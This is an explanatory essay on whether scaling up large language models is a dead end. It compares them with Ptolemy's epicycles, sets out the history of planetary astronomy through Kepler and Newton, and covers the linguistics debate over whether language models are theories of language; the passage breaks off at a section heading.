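# Is scaling up large language models a dead end? The argument and its comparison with Ptolemy's epicycles

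## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them up, which means giving them more internal numbers to adjust, more text to learn from and more computing power to learn with. Some researchers think this is a dead end because each enlargement brings a smaller gain than the last and none will arrive at whatever produces language and thought in people. They often compare the models to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who in the second century AD matched the movements of the planets by setting circles on circles. Astronomers could keep adding circles to his system without being led to the law of gravity.

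Several people who say this helped build the field. Brown University's (2026) report on a lecture by Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, says he sees the approach as "essentially a dead end". In Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 November, he repeats that systems trained only on written text will never reach human-level intelligence. The full title of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives his view of language models as "a dead end". The record so far favours scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), a news overview, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon, and says most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep making models stronger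 in the immediate future.

### What a language model is and how developers train it

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. Every connection between two units has a strength, which is a number that training can change. These numbers are the model's parameters. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

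*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) gives figures for the growth of language models. ELMo, released in 2018, had 94 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A child hears at most about ten million tokens a year, so it would take a child about 30,000 years to hear as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

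Training needs a measure of error, and for language models that measure is the loss. Suppose the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next. Its error on that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The loss is the average over many tokens:

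L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, having seen the ones before it. Lower is better, but no model can bring the loss to zero. After "The capital of France is" there is one good continuation, while after "Last night I dreamed about" there are thousands, and nothing in the text settles which one the writer chose. The part of the loss that comes from this kind of unpredictability is the irreducible loss.

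During training, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters accordingly, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of past training runs, that predict the loss from model size, amount of data and training compute.

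Next-token prediction on a large body of text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or to solve problems.

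Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. It rewards a model for getting something right, even if nobody has ever written the answer down, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching what people wrote. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model receives a problem and takes thousands of steps, perhaps hundreds of thousands, towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that single score to adjust how likely the model is to take each of the steps that led there. The model learns nothing from the attempt until it ends. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the grading by checking the final answer or running the code.

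Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer. A developer can let the model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both methods use more computing power per answer but don't need a larger model.

These distinctions matter because "scaling" can refer to any of the three. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues against the idea that general intelligence will come simply from scaling language models. When he began campaigning against that idea in 2022, scaling mostly meant bigger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and inference compute, rather than from size alone. An argument against bigger pretraining runs does not automatically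 apply to these other methods.

### Four meanings of "dead end"

The phrase "dead end" covers at least four claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The stalling claim is that further scaling will soon stop bringing useful gains. An engineer might accept it because she believes that developers have nearly used up the world's good text and that nothing will replace it. She could still think that ten times as much text, if it existed, would have brought language models to human ability. She could also think that the next generation of systems will be developed from these models, and that a good enough model is a respectable theory of language.

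Sutskever's view is closer to the ceiling claim, that scaling keeps helping but levels off below general human ability. He told Patel that present methods will "go some distance and then peter out", and added, "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'." The final "it" means a system that learns as well as a person does, which he thinks is 5 to 20 years away. He thinks companies could meanwhile earn "stupendous revenue" from the models they have, so he is not predicting imminent failure. His view also doesn't commit him to thinking that the work on language models is wasted, or to any position on what counts as a theory of language.

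The wrong-path claim is that research on language models contributes little to the kind of system that will eventually succeed. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, made a strong version of this claim when he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (repeated in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the breadth of human ability. Someone could agree with Chollet about the delay and still expect language models to improve every year, and even to reach human level at enormous expense, if they thought a better route was available and unexplored. They could also accept that the models explain a good deal about language.

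The explanation claim is that a language model, however accurate, is not a scientific theory of what it predicts. Kodner and colleagues, who are linguists, defend this claim while calling the models' test results "remarkable achievements" and granting that the technology has many useful applications. They compare the models to aeroplanes, which fly very well but do not explain how birds fly. Engineering success would not refute the claim, so a linguist can hold it and still expect language models to do every office job in the world by 2030.

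In practice, people combine these claims. LeCun argues both that language models have a ceiling and that they are the wrong path. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports him saying in 2026 that they are useful, and superhuman at translation and some coding, but that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records his advice to researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs". Patel took nearly the opposite view in an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas rather than on their own design. He does not accept that this makes them a dead end, and compares them to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still worth burning on the way to something else.

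### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely write the argument out in steps. Assembled from their essays and interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. Each further gain costs a multiple of what the last one cost.
2. Language models fit data without finding the mechanism behind the data.
3. More parameters and more data do not turn fit into mechanism.
4. A system without the mechanism cannot go far beyond the data it fits.

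Therefore scaling is a dead end.

The comparison with Ptolemy brings in one more premise, usually without anyone stating it:

5. There is a compact mechanism to find.

"Mechanism" here means the short rule or causal process that generates the data. A falling stone shows the difference between having the mechanism and only fitting the data. Ignoring air resistance, a stone falls d = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Someone who had never heard of gravity could instead fit a wave to measurements from the first three seconds. The curve d = 245(1 − cos 0.2t), with the angle in radians, matches those measurements to within 3 per cent. At ten seconds, however, it gives 347 metres when the true figure is 490, and at about 31 seconds it puts the stone back at its starting point. Adding more waves would improve the match over the first three seconds but would not by itself make the curve reliable at thirty.

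Premise 1, about rising cost, supports only the stalling claim. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, gives the example of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it took 15 times the computing power of its predecessor, but when Marcus tried it, it made up an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. Rising cost implies a stall only if one also assumes that money, chips and data cannot keep growing by the same multiple, or that at some point the gains are no longer worth the price.

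The explanation claim draws mainly on premise 2, that the models fit data without finding the mechanism. Rohit Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, makes this point in terms of patterns and generators. Many different programs can print the same output, so a learner given only the output may settle on a generator that fits all of it but is still the wrong one. If this happens in a language model, a correct prediction of the next word is no evidence that the model contains the rules people use to form sentences.

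Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that a larger model might find the mechanism after all, since the true rule is often the simplest way to predict well. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs a startup, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that adding data and parameters makes it denser, "but it's still a net", which means some holes remain.

Premise 4, on the limits of a system without the mechanism, turns this into a prediction about ability. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply the ceiling claim, but only if general human ability involves going far beyond familiar cases. Somebody who thinks most human work consists of variations on what others have already done could accept all three premises and still expect the ceiling to be very high.

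Astronomy had a compact mechanism of the kind described in premise 5. Kepler replaced the stacked circles with ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from a single law of force. The programmer Ash Vardanian, who drew the comparison in an October 2025 essay, expects by analogy that today's models will be replaced by "a more compact and principled foundation". But he also wonders whether intelligence might be irreducibly complex, since evolution does not optimise for elegance. Krishnan has a similar doubt about language models, writing that "there isn't just one law to discover, but legion".

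The wrong-path claim depends on premise 5 more than the other claims do. If a short set of principles lies behind intelligence, someone may find it another way, and the years and money spent on enlarging language models are a detour. Without such a set, any system with human-level ability will contain an enormous amount of fitted detail, no matter who builds it or how, and it becomes much harder to say what the more direct path would be. The explanation claim depends less on premise 5, because a theory of language could fill many volumes and people could still read and check it.

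## How Ptolemy's epicycles worked and why they were replaced

Ptolemy used one epicycle for each planet, and historians have found little sign that anyone added more to improve the fit with observations. Critics who compare language models with his astronomy often describe it differently, as Vardanian does when he writes of astronomers "layering dozens of cycles" to keep up with better observations.

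### Retrograde motion and the two circles

The planets drift slowly eastward against the stars from night to night. Every so often a planet stops, moves westward for some weeks, stops again and resumes its eastward drift. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion. Mars does this about every two years, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky and at its brightest. Mars seems to move backward because the Earth, which is moving faster on an inner orbit, overtakes it, just as a slower car seems to fall back when seen from a faster one.

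Greek astronomers, most of whom took the Earth to be at rest, reproduced the effect with two circles. The larger one, the deferent, goes round the Earth. A point travels along it, and this point is the centre of a smaller circle, the epicycle, which carries the planet. Suppose the deferent has radius R and turns at a rate ω, while the epicycle has radius r and turns at a rate Ω. The planet's position at time t is then:

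x = R cos ωt + r cos Ωt
y = R sin ωt + r sin Ωt

On the far side of the epicycle, the planet's motion around the epicycle adds to the epicycle's motion around the Earth, so the planet moves quickly eastward. On the near side the two motions oppose each other, and the planet goes backwards if its speed around the epicycle, rΩ, is greater than the speed of the epicycle's center, Rω.

Ptolemy fitted these sizes to observations, but they also correspond to the orbits of Mars and the Earth. The position of Mars relative to the Earth is its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's. If we treat both orbits as circles round the Sun and take the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1, the motion of Mars seen from the Earth combines a circle of radius 1.524, which takes 1.88 years, with a circle of radius 1, which takes a year. The deferent is therefore Mars's orbit, and the epicycle is the Earth's.

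Ptolemy gave every deferent a radius of 60 and Mars an epicycle of 39.5. That ratio is about 0.658, and the modern value is 1/1.524, or about 0.656. He was within about 0.3 per cent, using naked-eye observations and a system that wrongly put the Earth at rest. Florida State University's *Ancient Astronomy*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same comparison for the other planets. Jupiter's epicycle is just as accurate, at 11.5 against a modern 11.53, while Saturn's is about 3 per cent too large.

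Ptolemy's system ties the planets' motions to the Sun's in other ways too. *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, notes that the line from the centre of an outer planet's epicycle to the planet is always parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. In 79 years Mars goes round the sky 42 times and turns retrograde 37 times, and these two numbers add up to the number of years. The same is true of Jupiter (6 + 65 = 71) and Saturn (2 + 57 = 59). An astronomer who assumes the Earth is stationary has to add these relations separately, but they follow automatically if the Earth goes round the Sun once a year.

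### The eccentric and the equant

Mars's retrograde loops vary in size depending on where in the sky they occur, but two circles turning steadily round the Earth would make them all the same size. Hipparchus, the leading Greek astronomer of the second century BC, knew this but never produced a satisfactory theory of the planets.

He did better with the Sun, whose speed also varies. He measured 94½ days for spring and 92½ for summer. To reproduce the difference, he kept the Sun moving steadily round a circle but placed the Earth 1/24 of the radius away from the centre. Astronomers call this off-centre circle an eccentric.

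Ptolemy used an eccentric deferent for Mars and added another point, which later astronomers named the equant. It is as far from the deferent's centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre moves along the deferent so that, seen from the equant, it turns at a constant rate. It therefore moves faster on the side near the Earth and slower on the far side. As far as historians know, Ptolemy was also the first to show how to get the numbers in a planetary theory from specific dated observations. The observations he used span more than 800 years.

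Many later astronomers disliked the equant because they believed that heavenly motion had to be uniform and circular. The equant is nevertheless very close to the truth, as Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026) show in *Astronomia Ova*. In Kepler's theory a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the equant corresponds to the other, empty focus. The planet's rate of turning about the empty focus is proportional to 1/(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its distances from the two foci. On an ellipse r₁ + r₂ is constant, so when the ellipse is nearly round the product r₁r₂ hardly changes, and the rate of turning is nearly constant.

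An ellipse's eccentricity e, the distance between its foci divided by its length, measures how far it departs from a circle. A planet's slowest rate of turning about the empty focus is 1 − e² times its fastest. For Mars, e is about 0.093, so the rate varies by less than 1 per cent.

### Why circles can fit almost any path

Circles are easier to add up as complex numbers, where z = x + iy stands for a point in the plane. A point going round a circle of radius a at a rate k has position a exp(ikt), and a negative k makes it go round the other way. Putting an epicycle on an epicycle just adds a term:

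z(t) = a₁ exp(ik₁t) + a₂ exp(ik₂t) + … + aₙ exp(ikₙt)

When the rates are all whole-number multiples of one basic rate, this is a Fourier series, the standard way of building a repeating pattern out of simple waves. In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson used this to correct historians who thought Ptolemy's mathematics was too weak for the job. For any continuous closed path of finite length, a finite number of epicycles can keep the moving point within any chosen margin of error, however small, at all times.

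Hanson's most striking example is a planet with a square orbit. If it moves along the sides at constant speed, the radii of the circles are in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on, and the circles turn at rates of 1, −3, 5, −7 and so on. The error is largest at the corners, where it is 19 per cent of the distance from the centre to the corner with one circle, 10 per cent with two and 5 per cent with four. Hanson extended the result to many paths that never exactly repeat, and to paths over the surface of a solid.

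An astronomer can therefore learn almost nothing about what moves the planets from a good fit with many circles, since the same method would have fitted square orbits too. Ptolemy's fit was more informative because he used so few circles.

However, the number of circles is not a reliable measure of flexibility. The physicist Giovanni Gallavotti (2008) points out in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that Ptolemy's geometrical devices are often equivalent to infinitely many epicycles, most of them too small to matter.

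### A Kepler orbit written as circles

An elliptical orbit is a closed path, so it too is a sum of circles. Their sizes come from Kepler's own equations. Put the Sun at the origin and take the planet's mean distance as 1. Let M be an angle that grows steadily with time, by 360° per orbit. A second angle, E, gives the planet's place on the ellipse:

M = E − e sin E
z = cos E − e + i√(1 − e²) sin E

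If e is small, its square is much smaller, so a first approximation can ignore it. The square root then becomes 1, which leaves z ≈ exp(iE) − e. The equation for M becomes E ≈ M + e sin M, and therefore

exp(iE) ≈ exp(iM) (1 + ie sin M).

Since i sin M equals half of exp(iM) − exp(−iM), multiplying out gives

exp(iE) ≈ exp(iM) + (e/2) exp(2iM) − e/2.

Subtracting e gives the position:

z ≈ −3e/2 + exp(iM) + (e/2) exp(2iM)

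A slightly elliptical orbit consists of an offset of 3e/2, a circle of radius 1 and a small circle of radius e/2 that turns twice as fast. For Mars, the offset is 0.1395 and the small circle has a radius of 0.0465. Copernicus used the same arrangement to get rid of the equant, with an eccentric circle carrying an "epicyclet" of radius e/2.

Keeping the terms in e² shrinks the main circle slightly, to 1 − e²/2, and brings in two more circles. One has radius 3e²/8 and turns three times per orbit. The other has radius e²/8 and turns once per orbit in the opposite direction. For Mars their radii are 0.0032 and 0.0011. The errors fall quickly (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree):

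| Circles used for Mars | Largest error in its direction, seen from the Sun |
|---|---|
| One circle centred on the Sun | 10.7° |
| The same circle moved off centre by 3e/2 | 2.7° |
| With the circle of radius e/2 | about 10 arcminutes |
| With the next two circles | about 2 arcminutes |

This calculation doesn't involve gravity, and someone with good enough data could find the radii by trial and error. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), which analyzes how accurate such models could have become, concludes that fairly simple extensions would have matched the best observations of the late sixteenth century. Some needed only one or two extra epicycles, which was well within the mathematics of the time.

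### How many circles astronomers really used

In the usual story, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system was close to collapse. According to a late-1960s edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. In other accounts, Copernicus replaced 80 circles with 34.

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich tested the story that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables from the thirteenth century to the time of Copernicus, and found that they were based on plain Ptolemaic theory, with an eccentric, an equant and a single epicycle for each outer planet. Almost all the numbers were Ptolemy's own. Gingerich then used the tables to calculate daily positions for three centuries.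 These agreed so closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early 1500s, that Stoeffler must have been using the same simple system. If a better version with more epicycles had existed, Stoeffler would have had every reason to use it.

In Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments*, Gingerich calls the popular story of epicycles piled on epicycles "complete nonsense", but he mentions one real case. Astronomers in the Islamic world, among them Ibn al-Shatir in fourteenth-century Damascus, used epicycles on epicycles to replace the equant with uniform circular motion. They did this for philosophical reasons, and it did not improve the fit to observations.

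The figure of 34 circles is Copernicus's own first estimate, given at the end of an early sketch of his theory. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, an essay on the period, quotes his breakdown: seven circles for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. His finished book rearranged the system and added more devices, so even he would have had trouble giving a final count.

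The figure of 80 has much weaker support. Gingerich cites the historian Robert Palter, who traced the contrast between 80 and 34 to Arthur Berry's 1898 history of astronomy. When Gingerich counted only the circles that determine longitude, a planet's position along the zodiac, he got 15 for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus.

Robert Griffiths disputed some of Gingerich's conclusions in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988). Gingerich was mainly criticising Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who argued that Ptolemaic astronomy was in crisis before Copernicus. Griffiths replied that Kuhn had never measured complexity by counting circles. He also pointed to a rival school of astronomers who used only spheres centred on the Earth. One of them, Girolamo Fracastoro, needed 79, and Copernicus may have been reacting to the fact that there were two competing systems. This is a fair defence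 of Kuhn, but Griffiths accepts that, contrary to the popular story, the number of Ptolemaic circles did not grow. He also found no firm support for Kuhn's account in the history Kuhn relied on.

The accuracy of the tables doesn't fit the popular story either. Stoeffler's positions for Mars were sometimes wrong by as much as 5°, about ten times the width of the full Moon. Tables based on Copernicus were no more accurate, and Kepler complained of errors of nearly 5° in 1625.

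Copernicus knew that the old planetary tables were inaccurate. In notes bound into his own copy, he recorded that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its predicted place and Saturn one and a half degrees behind. Gingerich's *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* (1974) concludes that this must have been in early 1504, because the tables had that combination of errors at almost no other time. But Copernicus never gave such errors as a reason for moving the Sun to the centre. He knew that he could correct them by changing the numbers in the old system.

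Predictions improved greatly only with Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, which reduced the errors for Mars from degrees to a small fraction of a degree.

### Kepler and the eight arcminutes

Kepler had Tycho Brahe's observations, which were accurate to within one or two arcminutes. He spent about five years working on the orbit of Mars. Mars has the most eccentric orbit of the planets that are easy to observe, so errors in a theory show up there first.

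One of the models he tried was Ptolemaic in style, with the Sun in the Earth's place. Mars moved on a circle, the Sun stood off centre by a distance a, and the equant stood on the other side of the centre at a distance b. Ptolemy had always made a and b equal, but Kepler let them differ. Up to terms in e², the direction of Mars from the Sun is then

M + (a + b) sin M + ½a(a + b) sin 2M,

while on the true ellipse it is

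M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M.

The two formulas agree if a is 5e/4 and b is 3e/4, a ratio of 5 to 3. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) reports the same ratio for the best possible version of Ptolemy's scheme. This ratio gives directions that are right to about 2 arcminutes, but the distances are wrong. Mars at its closest should be 1 − e from the Sun, but the model puts it at 1 − 5e/4, too near by 2.3 per cent of its mean distance.

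Setting a and b both equal to e, as Ptolemy would have done, corrects the distances but introduces an error in the directions. The last term becomes e² sin 2M, which is too small by ¼e² sin 2M. For Mars, this error is at most 0.0022 radians, or about 7 arcminutes, though smaller terms increase it slightly at some points in the orbit.

Kepler found a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Moore and colleagues note that nobody in antiquity could have measured such a small difference, but it was several times larger than the errors in Tycho's observations. *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) puts the equant's error at 30 arcminutes. Part of the gap between the two figures may arise because, when Mars is close to the Earth, the same displacement looks about three times as large from the Earth as from the Sun.

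Kepler gave up both the circle and the equant. In his *Astronomia Nova* of 1609, Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

Kepler did not have to do this to account for the 8 arcminutes. He could have added a couple of small circles, which would have corrected both the directions and the distances. But he wanted a physical cause for the motion. He believed that the Sun drove the planets, and he could not see how an empty point in space could regulate a planet's speed. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* suggests that if Ptolemy's scheme had fitted the data better, Kepler's laws might have been discovered and accepted a few decades later. *Had the planet mars not existed* (2009) similarly argues that without Mars the equant would have remained the standard theory for some time longer.

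### What Newton's law added

Ptolemy modeled each planet separately, so an astronomer could double the size of both of Jupiter's circles without changing its predicted positions in the sky. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013), a guide to teaching the subject, points out that the system does not even determine the order of the planets. Copernicus removed this freedom by explaining the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as images of the Earth's orbit. They must therefore all be the same size, which fixes the distances of the planets.

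Fixing the distances also reveals the pattern described by Kepler's third law. If P is a planet's period in years and a now stands for its mean distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, then P²/a³ equals 1 for every planet. Florida State University's lecture notes calculate this ratio from Ptolemy's numbers and get 1.10 for Mercury, 1.02 for Venus, 1.01 for Mars, 0.99 for Jupiter and 1.11 for Saturn. The pattern was in his tables for almost 1,500 years, but his system gave nobody a reason to look for it.

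Newton explained it in 1687. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Equal areas in equal times follow from any force that always points towards the Sun. The ellipses and the third law follow from the r² in the formula.

Newton's law covers cases that nobody has observed. Gallavotti's example is a solar system in which Jupiter's orbit is twice its actual width. Greek astronomers could not have worked out how the planets would move in it, because they got all their numbers from the motions they saw. The law also applies to a new comet after only a few nights of observation, and to the moons of Jupiter.

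Newton's law of gravity can also show that something is missing. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Astronomers assumed that the law was right and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. An astronomer fitting circles to Uranus could have accounted for the same deviation by adding another small epicycle, and would have had no reason to search for a planet.

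After Newton, astronomers such as Laplace still described planetary motions as sums of circles, written as long series of periodic terms. Gallavotti calls Newtonian mechanics the "most brilliant confirmation" of the Greek idea. Ptolemy had to fit the size of each circle to observations, whereas Laplace could calculate it from Newton's law of gravitation, given the masses and the orbits.

### Dead end or step towards Kepler?

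There is a good case that Ptolemy's astronomy was a step toward the theories that replaced it. Kepler called the equant hypothesis "a cornerstone" of his work, and his models of Mars began from it. Copernicus could work out the relative sizes of the planets' orbits from Ptolemy's epicycles once he assumed that the Earth moves. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell thought that the true part of a theory could be worth far more than its errors. His example was the Greek discovery that complicated motions in the sky are combinations of circular ones, which he said no later discovery had made less valuable.

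The practice of adding circles is harder to defend. Each new circle would have reduced the remaining errors in the predictions, and one such error led Kepler to look for something else. Adding more circles would not have led astronomers to the idea that the Earth moves, or that one force acts on all the planets. Copernicus concluded that the Earth moves mainly by looking for a unified arrangement of the planets, with hardly any new data. Kepler needed both Tycho's observations and the conviction that the Sun physically caused the planets' motion.

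Even then, some good astronomers replaced Kepler's equal-area rule with one that was easier to use. In the mid-1600s Seth Ward, Ismaël Boulliau and others accepted his ellipses but put an exact equant at the empty focus. This made a planet's position much easier to calculate, because the equal-area rule requires solving an equation by repeated approximation.

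## How critics compare language models to epicycles

Some critics who compare language models to Ptolemy's system liken the epicycles to the models' parameters. Others liken them to the corrections that developers add after pretraining, such as tools and extra reasoning steps. Not all of these critics think that language models are a dead end.

### The comparison term by term

The two versions match the parts of Ptolemy's astronomy to different things:

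| Astronomy | If parameters are the epicycles | If patches are the epicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions of the planets | The training text | The tasks people give the model |
| A circle, with its size and speed | A parameter | A tool, a reasoning procedure or a round of fine-tuning |
| Error in the predicted positions | The loss | Wrong answers and failed tasks |
| Adding a circle | Training a larger model | Adding a patch for one kind of mistake |
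| The belief that heavenly motion is circular | The design of the network | The pretrained model underneath the patches |
| Newton's law | The rules or causes behind the text | A way of learning that needs no patches |

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behaviour developers want.

The parameter version of the comparison depends on the mathematical fact that a large enough neural network, like a sum of circles, can approximate almost anything. Its good fit is therefore weak evidence of what produced the data. The patch version depends on the popular story that astronomers kept adding circles. They hardly ever did, so this version works better as a description of a bad habit than as a historical parallel.

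Evidence about one version of the comparison often has no bearing on the other. For example, giving a model a calculator adds a patch but no parameters, so a small model with dozens of tools would alarm critics who worry about patches while reassuring those who worry about parameters.

Neural networks also differ from sums of circles in important ways. Ptolemy modelled each planet separately, whereas a language model uses one set of parameters for French poetry, tax law and computer code, which may lead training to favour rules that hold across all of them. Adding circles to Ptolemy's model only produces a larger sum of circles, while a neural network could in principle contain a calculation that uses the inverse-square law. Experiments are needed to determine whether training ever produces such a calculation.

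The last row of the table is the most problematic. Astronomers can use Newton's law to say exactly what Ptolemy was missing. Nobody can yet say exactly what language models are missing about language or thought, and each critic has a different idea of what it is.

### Prediction and explanation in linguistics

Linguists were already comparing language models to epicycles in early 2023, in a dispute over whether a language model can be a theory of language. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024), a chapter that first circulated in 2023, argues that it can. Piantadosi is arguing against the tradition of Noam Chomsky, whose followers look for formal rules that generate the sentences of a language and believe that children are born with part of the necessary knowledge. He points out that language models learned grammar without any such rules or knowledge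 built in.

Two critics, Rawski and Baumont, replied almost at once that the Sun-centred theory of the planets "predicted worse, yet explained far more" (quoted by Fulton, 2023, in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*). Kodner and colleagues develop the same point by comparing language models to Ptolemy and theoretical linguistics to Copernicus. They argue that linguistics can therefore be the better science even if "Ptolemy and LLMs win the prediction game".

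These critics use subject-verb agreement to illustrate what they mean by an explanation. Most English speakers accept "I say she walks" but not "I say she walk". Linguists account for this with a rule that copies the subject's person and number onto the verb. Because the rule refers to sentence structure, not word order, it predicts that no language will make its verbs agree with whatever noun comes third. A language model may well give "walks" a higher probability than "walk", but nobody can read a prediction about other languages from its parameters.

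Kodner and colleagues also found that a wrong rule could pass part of BLiMP, a widely used collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A program could get every item on subject-verb agreement right by making the verb agree with the first noun, but that rule fails on "In the gardens stands a statue". A perfect score on those items therefore can't show that a model has learned how English agreement works.

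Piantadosi's argument that fitting can amount to theorising also uses gravity. Suppose a physicist isn't sure whether the force between two bodies falls off as 1/r or as 1/r². She can put both possibilities into one formula and fit the number α to her measurements:

F = α(1/r) + (1 − α)(1/r²)

If α comes out close to 0, the inverse-square law wins, and fitting a parameter has decided between two theories. Piantadosi then writes the formula in a less helpful way:

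F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / ln((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator is r² written another way, so the two formulas are identical, but it takes some work to see what α = 0 means in the second. He considers a trained language model a much worse case of the same problem, with billions of parameters instead of one. He says the theory "is certainly in there", but working out what it is would be a research project of its own.

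Kodner and colleagues answer that the physicist already had both laws from classical mechanics before she fitted anything, so the fitting only chose between them. They prefer the example of predicting how three bodies move under one another's gravity. This problem has no general closed-form solution, and researchers have had promising results with neural networks, but nobody proposes those networks as a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. Kodner and colleagues also ask whether medieval astronomers would ever have reached a Sun-centred system if they had assumed that the right theory was already somewhere inside Ptolemy's.

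Ptolemy's numbers contained part of the right theory, since his epicycle for Mars is the Earth's orbit. But this explained nothing to anyone until Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves. Similarly, a language model could contain a good account of English grammar without linguists understanding the grammar any better. This supports Kodner and colleagues' claim about explanation, at least until somebody extracts the account, but it gives no reason to think that larger models will stop improving.

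### The charge that a network could fit anything

Chomsky's objection is more sweeping. In a letter to Gary Marcus that Piantadosi quotes, he imagines a physicist who announces a two-word theory that explains everything, "Anything goes". This theory would fit all the laws of nature, but it would fit every impossible law equally well. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) explain how this objection relates to epicycles. If neural networks can approximate any pattern, we learn nothing about language from their ability to approximate it, just as we learn nothing about the planets from the ability of epicycles to approximate their motions.

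Piantadosi has two answers. First, a trained model carries out one particular computation, so it can no longer fit arbitrary data. Second, networks that are equally flexible in theory perform very differently in practice. A simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function, but it predicts text poorly. Older designs that read a sentence one word at a time also did worse than today's. Researchers can therefore learn from which designs succeed, and they can remove part of a network to see which abilities suffer.

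Chomsky also complains that the models can't be used to answer the questions "Why this? Why not that?" Piantadosi replies that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold rather than others.

Futrell and Mahowald also argue that different systems are more likely to arrive at similar solutions when a problem has many competing demands, because fewer solutions can meet them all. By contrast, a computer can sort a list of numbers by any of dozens of methods, so two programs that both sort correctly may have little in common. In vision, different systems do seem to arrive at similar solutions. Engineers trained a network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs, without trying to imitate the brain. Its early layers came to detect edges, as cells early in the visual system do, and its later layers came to resemble later stages of visual processing in primates.

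By this standard, predicting the planets was an easy problem. The five planets moved smoothly and their motions nearly repeated, so many different devices could have predicted them. A system that learns language has to meet far more demands. This makes similar solutions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and Futrell and Mahowald admit that the evidence is less clear for language than for vision.

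In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 published commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that language models have not matched linguistic theory at explaining human language, and they don't conclude that the models should replace linguistics. They reject only the further inference that models trained on strings of words can represent nothing but strings of words. They point out that children learn to speak from sounds, and nobody infers that children can represent nothing but sounds.

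### Counting parameters

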